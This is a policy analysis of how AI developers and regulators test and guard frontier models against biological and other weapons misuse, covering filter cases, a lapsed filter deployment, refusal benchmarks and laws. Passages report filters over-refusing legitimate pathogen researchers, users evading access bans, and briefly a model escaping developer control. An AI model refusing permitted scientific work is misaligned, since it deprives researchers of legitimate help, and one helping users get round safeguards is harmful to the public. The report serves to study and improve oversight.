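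These last two proposals address a weakness in thresholds. OpenAI's High category covers models ranging from those that give novices just enough meaningful help to create a known threat to those just short of Critical. Filters that are adequate for the least capable models in that range may not be adequate for the most capable.

GovAI also wants companies to publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests, with separate results for different areas of biology. A low overall rate can hide serious harm to science. Suppose 1% of legitimate biology questions come from people who study dangerous pathogens, and a filter blocks 40% of those questions and none of the rest. The overall error rate is only 0.4%, but the filter is close to unusable for some of the researchers who develop vaccines and treatments.

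The usual remedy is to relax restrictions for trusted users. For Opus 4, Anthropic offered exemptions from some filters to organisations it already had a relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. It continued to monitor them and could turn the filters back on. In its framework, OpenAI also suggests identity checks and different limits for different users.

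A developer that vets users has to decide whom to exclude. A rule that favours existing customers is easy to administer and probably safer, but it suits large institutions better than small university laboratories. Looser rules would include more scientists but raise the chance of trusting the wrong person.

GovAI recommends introducing trusted access as models become more useful to science. Under trusted access, a developer may loosen the model's own safeguards for vetted users, and GovAI recommends extra oversight wherever this happens. Most current evaluations focus on these safeguards. GovAI also has a framework for judging them together with other protections, including access controls and monitoring after release, but it is still preliminary.

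## What have events after release shown about the tests?

After releasing a model, a developer can compare its tests with how people use the model. Two accounts that Anthropic published in 2026 allow this comparison. In August it disclosed that its biological filters had not been running for a large group of contractors. In September it described scientists who had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development.

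### Working scientists with unclear aims

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes five cases. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind from its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, so outsiders can't check its interpretation of the cases.

| Case | Work done with Claude | What the filters did |
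|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests, but Claude later helped edit other material from the project |
| 2 | Planning and data analysis for research on a virus with pandemic potential | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A complete grant application for research on a family of viruses, drafted in about an hour | Allowed it |
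| 4 | Computer design of toxin-based molecules, with a stated medical aim | Allowed most of it |
| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Allowed most of it |

ABC News' headline *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is therefore only partly right. In the last three cases, Claude did most of what the researchers asked. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the first case, but the operator of the service behind them returned within days.

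Anthropic established that the users had evaded its ban on access from certain countries and that some of the work had state or military connections, but not that anyone wanted a weapon. It calls the people involved working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots", but also reports that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate.

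Some of the behaviour looks suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. Scientists also keep unpublished work confidential, and anyone using Claude from a banned country has to hide, whatever the research is for. The same experiments can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus.

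A scientist's own intent may not settle the matter either, because the intent that matters may be that of whoever pays for the research. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

### What the cases imply for tests with novices

Experiments with novices reveal little about people like these, who already had scientific training and, in some cases, access to specialised laboratories. A model might help them mainly by speeding up their work or improving their choice of experiments.

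Anthropic designed the filter to keep novices from getting information about known weapons, so it let the toxin research through. A test of whether the filter worked as designed would have recorded a success. The weakness was Anthropic's choice of whom to guard against, which refusal scores cannot measure.

The second case also provides a rough check on Anthropic's decision to release Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 with only ordinary safeguards. The researcher used that model, and later another of Anthropic's weaker models, for several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. This supports the release decision, although the judgment is Anthropic's own.

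Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable rather than typical, so they don't show that experts are more dangerous than novices. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

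Anthropic concludes that filters can't reliably identify intent in advanced biology, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most capable models for such work. Trusted access would help with anonymous accounts, but the researcher in the second case worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional setting, and checking someone's employer can confirm who they are without revealing what the employer wants.

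### An estimate of how many groups might try

Observing real users could also improve estimates of how often anyone attempts to make a weapon, which capability tests can't measure. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes such an estimate for novel weapons. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises it:

- The chance that a given well-funded group makes an attempt is 1% to 10%.
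- The chance that an attempt succeeds is also 1% to 10%.
- If it succeeds, the chance that someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident is 5% to 20% per decade.

Multiplying these gives a risk per group of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Mowshowitz quotes overall estimates ten times as high, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce. He thinks the estimated chance of an attempt is too low for large states, given their history.

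The first figure is a guess about incentives. The September cases barely improve that estimate because none was a confirmed attempt, but they do show that some state-supported scientists doing sensitive research want these models enough to evade a ban.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic first released a model with its biological filters in May 2025, after red teaming them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

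The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning about conversations the filters would have flagged.

This undermines the usual argument for several layers of protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a live filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and a later review misses 10% of those that get past it. Together they miss only 1%, but if one setting disables both, they miss every dangerous request, however well each did in testing.

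Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got one of these jobs.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent through these platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and another 30 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

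That is good evidence against blatant misuse on a large scale, but weaker evidence against careful misuse. The search relied on a model to flag harmful content, and the September cases show that worrying research can look like ordinary science. The random sample also contained only 30 conversations. Even if 10% of the conversations it was drawn from had been harmful, a sample of that size would have missed them all about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

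Anthropic later raised its February 2026 rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also worries that it may have missed similar gaps. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right concern because the mistake lasted so long and affected so many people. The report also describes a few contractors who obtained unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is not open to the public. Anthropic had logs to review in that case and judged the risk to be low.

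Red teaming measures how hard a filter is to defeat where it is running, but not whether it is running everywhere. A developer could check that by sending a request the filter should block through every channel and confirming that it is blocked. Anthropic's own red teamers accidentally ran a test of this sort on the company's nuclear classifier.

### Safeguards that change after launch

Even a safeguard that runs everywhere may change after it is tested. SecureBio tracks such changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) report in *BioTIER* that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and that each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. They sorted the prompts into three tiers by who should get an answer.

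| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk, with potential for catastrophe | 249 | Nobody among general users |
| Research with both useful and harmful applications | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio reports what share of the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers a model refuses and what share of the 144 harmless prompts it answers. Marshall and colleagues varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

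While preparing the paper, they gave four leading models the same prompts again and found that some scores had moved. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes changes in both directions:

- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the risky prompts to refusing 74%.
- xAI's Grok 4.7 went from refusing 88.5% of them in early October 2026 to about 80% a month later.
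- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 to 56.7% on November 5, while still refusing about 99% of the risky ones.

SecureBio attributes the changes in Grok and Claude to the filters around the models, because the number of requests blocked before the model could answer had changed. Gemini's refusals had also shifted from the model itself to an outside filter. A developer can change a filter without releasing a new model, so protection may change under the same product name.

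Some of these changes are improvements. After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests and checked that it still caught harmful ones. The rise in Claude Opus 5.5's score meant it answered about 28 more of the 144 harmless questions, which matters to biologists who rely on it.

Grok's result is harder to interpret because the combined score doesn't show which tier of prompts changed. A fall of 8.5 points means that Grok answered about 34 more of the 398 risky prompts. If the additional prompts were all in the middle tier, Grok became more permissive about research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should have access to, but if they were all in the top tier, the change was much more serious.

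BioTIER also doesn't measure whether an answer would help anyone, but its prompts stay the same, so it is well suited to detecting changes in how a model responds. A developer that loosens a filter after launch should repeat the tests it based the release on.

### If a similar model is free to download

An open-weight model of similar ability may appear some months after a closed one, and anyone can then use it without safeguards. People disagree about what withholding dangerous help in the closed model achieves after that.

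One view is that restricting models achieves little, because people who are refused will go elsewhere. For example, the service in the September report's first case began using more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about cybersecurity, similarly objects that Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 while an equally capable model is freely available. The restrictions also inconvenience legitimate scientists.

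Developers can also use a competitor's closed model to catch up. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories to train their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Its own research found that a model trained this way could help with dangerous biological tasks even when the copied answers contained little biology. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to copying, but if the finding is right, training a model to refuse biology questions does not stop others from copying its ability to help with them.

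The other answer is that a delay is worth having. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous ability today, a downloadable one will match it in six months, and a defence against the resulting threat will be ready in twelve. Effective safeguards on the closed model would cut the public's exposure from a year to six months. If the downloadable model were only three months behind, the safeguards would shorten it by only three months, and if nobody were working on a defence, they would just postpone the danger.

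The lag in biology matters here, and it may differ from the lag on general benchmarks. The developer of an open-weight model can lengthen it by leaving hazardous biology out of the training data, though someone who downloads the model can shorten it again by training the model on some of that material.

Comparing the abilities of open and closed models can also understate the risk from open ones. An open model with its safeguards removed could be a year behind a closed model and still give an attacker more help, because the closed model's safeguards make it refuse. How much help a determined attacker can get therefore depends heavily on the best downloadable model, even while closed models are ahead.

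The second September case gives some support to withholding. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models left the researcher with weaker ones, which Anthropic estimated gave much less help. The developer of a closed model can also notice such work and warn others, but it has no record of what someone does with a downloaded model. That advantage disappears if refusals drive the same people to open models.

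Withholding probably works best against novices, who may not know how to run a large model themselves or remove its safeguards. It works less well against organised groups with technical staff, such as the service that redirected its customers' requests. For those groups, it matters more whether the developer of the next open-weight model tests it before publishing the weights.

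## What can governments and outside evaluators require?

A company that publishes a model's weights without testing the model may never have promised to test it, and only a legal requirement can bind such a company. European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, and California law requires large developers to publish how they do so. The US federal government still relies on voluntary agreements, although members of Congress have made three stricter proposals.

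| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Treat CBRN as one of those risks |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
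| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Let the government review models before release, mainly for cyber risk |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Hire an external auditor, among other steps |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Proposed | Accept outside testing that could lead the government to block a model |

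### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models mainly by how much computation went into training them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, transparency and copyright duties apply to models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them (including by red teaming), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

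The EU AI Act doesn't specify which tests companies must run. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply, though following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied. A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties and must meet them another way.

Signatories to the code must treat CBRN as a systemic risk. The code's definition of this risk covers both accidents and attacks, and includes models that lower the barriers to entry or significantly increase the harm a malicious actor could do. This is broader than most companies' own thresholds. It could cover a model that helps a trained microbiologist but not a beginner, and it includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta leave out of their thresholds.

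The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model for these evaluations. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

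Providers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so these powers work best on models that run on a company's own servers. For open-weight models, the duty to assess risks before release matters much more than the power to recall a model.

Specialised biological models may escape the rules. ESM3, which designs proteins, took just over 10²⁴ operations to train, according to its developer, EvolutionaryScale. That falls between the two limits. Another gap, described in Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now*, is that the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it passes the lower limit and can generate language, images or video, which a protein model may not do. Yet the Act's criteria for identifying systemic risk include work with biological sequences.

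Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3's relevance to biological risk in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* and conclude that the stricter duties should apply to it and to similar models. The gap also affects assessments of chatbots, because agents can increasingly run specialised software for their users. A regulator could receive a careful assessment of the chatbot and nothing about the biological tool it operates.

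### Results that a regulator can't compare

The Act gives the Commission's AI Office access to companies' results, but the Office still has to interpret them. GovAI found in its October 2026 report on biological risk under the Act that companies' tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

Companies can report the same result differently. Suppose 2% of novices complete a task with internet search and 6% complete it with a model. One company could report that its model triples the success rate, while another could report a gain of 4 percentage points. A third company that included an older chatbot in its baseline would report a smaller gain, even if its model were just as helpful.

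GovAI also found that the Office has little insight into how providers monitor and respond to warning signs, before or after release. Its report makes nine recommendations, five of them priorities:

- Evaluate the versions of models that vetted users get through trusted access.
- Set up monitoring and incident reporting for biological risk after release.
- Report how well safeguards work and how hard they are to defeat.
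- Attach a named response to each capability threshold.
- Report biological uplift in a standard format.

The recommendation on trusted access addresses the largest gap, because a dishonest insider at a vetted laboratory would use the version of the model with fewer refusals. Monitoring after release would have been relevant to the case of Anthropic's contractors, who had unfiltered access for eleven months without the company noticing.

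If a standard format has every company report the same few measures, developers may concentrate on improving those, and the measures may go out of date as quickly as knowledge benchmarks have. The Office could avoid much of this by standardising what companies disclose about a test, such as the baseline and the number of participants, without prescribing the test. Some of GovAI's recommendations would need new guidance from the Office or a revised code, so companies can ignore them for now.

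### How California and New York define the harm

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't prescribe any particular test. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU could fine a large company.

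The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as one route to such harm. Unlike most companies' thresholds, the definition applies whether or not the person receiving the help is a novice.

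The law's definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion works like a baseline, and it matters because a model can give expert-level help without providing uplift. In Amazon's study, the model gave expert-level instruction for all four types of weapon but produced material uplift for only one. A company could accept that its model gives such instruction and still argue that the definition doesn't cover it, because people could have found the same material with a search engine.

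New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states require the harm to come from a single incident, unlike a federal draft from June 2026. If one person used a model's help in ten separate attacks that each killed six people, the total of 60 deaths would exceed the states' threshold, but no single attack would.

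The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 with the other two as a leading frontier safety law. How much these laws achieve will depend on enforcement. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the US and abroad.

### Voluntary review in Washington

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a period before release in which the government can review a model. It also created classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency runs. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment. The order is mainly about cybersecurity. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, it also disclaims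 any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for a model.

The September accord between the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

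The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. An audit of whether a company follows its own rules also doesn't measure what its model can do. A company whose rules set no nuclear threshold could pass such an audit without anyone having tested its model for nuclear risk.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) compared the three main proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

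| Proposal | Who would test | Power over a release | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
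| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a model, but with no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, although the June order disclaims any such power. If they are right, companies already treat the voluntary review almost as a requirement, but have no published rules to appeal to.

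The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would have the government itself do the testing. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or an insider could misuse it, before any public release. The sponsors' outline adds civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

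The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would start almost at once, but most of its other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Eighteen months also separate Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its stronger safeguards, from GPT-6.2 Astra. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the proposals' sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

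According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises from Politico's account. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would not count.

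The "imminent" requirement would be very hard to meet with existing tests. A laboratory trial might show that a model doubles novices' chance of success, but it can't show that anyone is about to attempt an attack. The government might therefore lack the power to act even if evaluators gave it strong evidence of a dangerous capability. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson, in a statement to Politico quoted by Bot Mutiny, called the proposals sensible and said the company had been advocating them to federal and state lawmakers since June.

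### Can the government's testers keep up?

The value of a power to block models depends on the quality of the testing behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a similar plan, which would require models to pass an assessment before release, would have real force only if the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

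In June 2026, Trahan's office put the centre's appropriation at $15 million, while the June draft proposed $100 million a year. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. At that price, the whole appropriation would pay for seven trials a year and leave about $1.7 million for everything else, including work on cyber risks.

The same institute questions the plan's reliance on private assessors, since that industry would have to grow from almost nothing. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent. That is a good argument while the number stays small, but it gets weaker if many smaller companies start releasing open-weight models that need the same scrutiny.

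The US centre focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the Energy Department's nuclear security agency leads on nuclear and radiological ones. The UK AI Security Institute covers chemical and biological misuse, cyber capabilities, the strength of safeguards and the risk of losing control of AI. The US centre and the UK institute have both needed companies' agreement to access unreleased models.

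They publish much less than they test. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly released reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both reports covered biology. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes progress across many models, which is useful for following the technology but doesn't show whether a particular release was safe. To judge that, outsiders often depend on a few sentences in the developer's own report, and the developer chooses which findings to mention.

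### How independent are outside evaluators?

Private evaluators publish more detail about individual models, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what voluntary access can provide. OpenAI supplied versions without filters and a version without trained refusals. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions for getting the model's best performance but kept control of its own methods. It had less than three weeks for the work and published a summary 15 days after the model's release.

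SecureBio wasn't entitled to any of this. OpenAI could have offered only the public version, and the filters would have hidden the model's failures to refuse. It could also have launched despite the warning. The EU's code calls for signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or when the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

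Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. That condition rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to go easy on the developer. A regulator could remove most of that pressure by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee from the developer.

Governments already pay for some of this work. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the EU's AI Office had hired a consortium to monitor CBRN threats from AI, with SecureBio developing the biological tests. SecureBio had earlier won a contract from the US centre. Public funding makes evaluators less dependent on developers, but it may also make them reluctant to criticise the agency that hired them.

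GovAI belongs to the same consortium, so it advises the Office on biological testing while recommending that the Office require more testing. The recommendations may well be right, but the field is very small. Luca Righetti of GovAI, for instance, is an author of Active Site's trial, GovAI's proposed standard for safeguards, and STREAM, the standard for reporting benchmark results. When the same people design the tests, write the standards and advise the regulators, they can easily share a mistake, such as focusing too much on novices.

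The SAFE AI Act proposes putting evaluators inside companies. This would give them more time, since they could start while a model was still in training, and would let them see internal disagreements that outside tests don't reveal. But evaluators who share an office with a product team for years may come to share its assumptions. Regular rotation and a legal right to report to the government without the company's consent would help.

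### Publishing enough without helping an attacker

Secrecy can protect the public or protect a company from embarrassment, and an outsider usually can't tell which. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. They also describe the less dramatic practice of reporting only the results from a model with its safeguards in place, so that the model looks less dangerous than it would be if someone defeated those safeguards.

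One proposed solution to the conflict is for a developer to leave sensitive details out of its public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Readers would then know that someone qualified had reviewed the omitted details.

This arrangement would suit OpenAI's exercise with two pandemic experts, because OpenAI withheld the specific results. A government laboratory could read the transcripts and say publicly whether it agreed that the model was weak at inventing threats. Outsiders, who cannot check OpenAI's verdict themselves, would then have a second organisation's judgement, and the statement would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

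Much of the rest needs no protection. STREAM asks companies to report how many questions a test had, which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were active, how often the graders agreed and how long the company had to interpret the results before release, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. STREAM also asks what result would have changed the company's conclusion. This is probably the most useful disclosure on the list, because it is hard to invent a convincing answer afterwards.

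Even harmless-looking numbers can be risky to publish. A public table of refusal rates lets regulators and customers compare models, but someone with bad intentions can also use it to find the model that refuses least. People do switch models, as the service in Anthropic's September report did when it moved biology requests to more permissive ones. Computer security researchers usually tell the company about a fault first and publish after it has had time to fix it, and SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra worked much like that. This approach fails when a company declines to fix the fault, and for an open-weight model there may be no fix.

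The laws also differ in who sees the full version. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe and justify what it removed and keep the originals for five years. Under the EU's code, the AI Office receives a fuller report than the public does. The European arrangement handles hazardous detail more safely because a regulator can check whether a redaction was justified. But the Office needs people who can judge the contents, which may be why it is hiring consultants.

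### Does any rule cover incentives?

None of these laws explicitly requires a developer to assess whether its model would make a government more likely to want or use a nuclear or biological weapon. Nor do the three proposals in Congress, as Hashim and colleagues describe them. SB 53's weapons provision covers a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, so it would not apply if a government started a nuclear programme because a rival's AI frightened it.

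The AI Act is slightly broader, because its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public security. A provider could argue that a destabilising advance is a harm of this kind. But the code describes CBRN risk in terms of what malicious actors can do, and the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would produce much of the effect on deterrence.

A clause in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a rule about incentives. It would let the US centre make companies set and observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think the clause could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A slower pace might calm a rival that feared a sudden military disadvantage, but it might also alarm Americans who feared that the rival would not slow down. The clause wouldn't require anyone to assess which effect was more likely.

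A developer would be poorly placed to do that anyway, since the answer depends on intelligence about other governments. American law offers a precedent for giving the task to the state. From the mid-1970s, it required the executive branch to send Congress an arms control impact statement with its budget requests for nuclear weapons programmes, and for other large military programmes that might affect arms control. A government could use classified evidence to write a similar statement about a major advance in AI, without waiting for a particular model's launch. The statement would still be a judgment rather than a measurement, and an administration that wanted the technology would have a motive to find it harmless.
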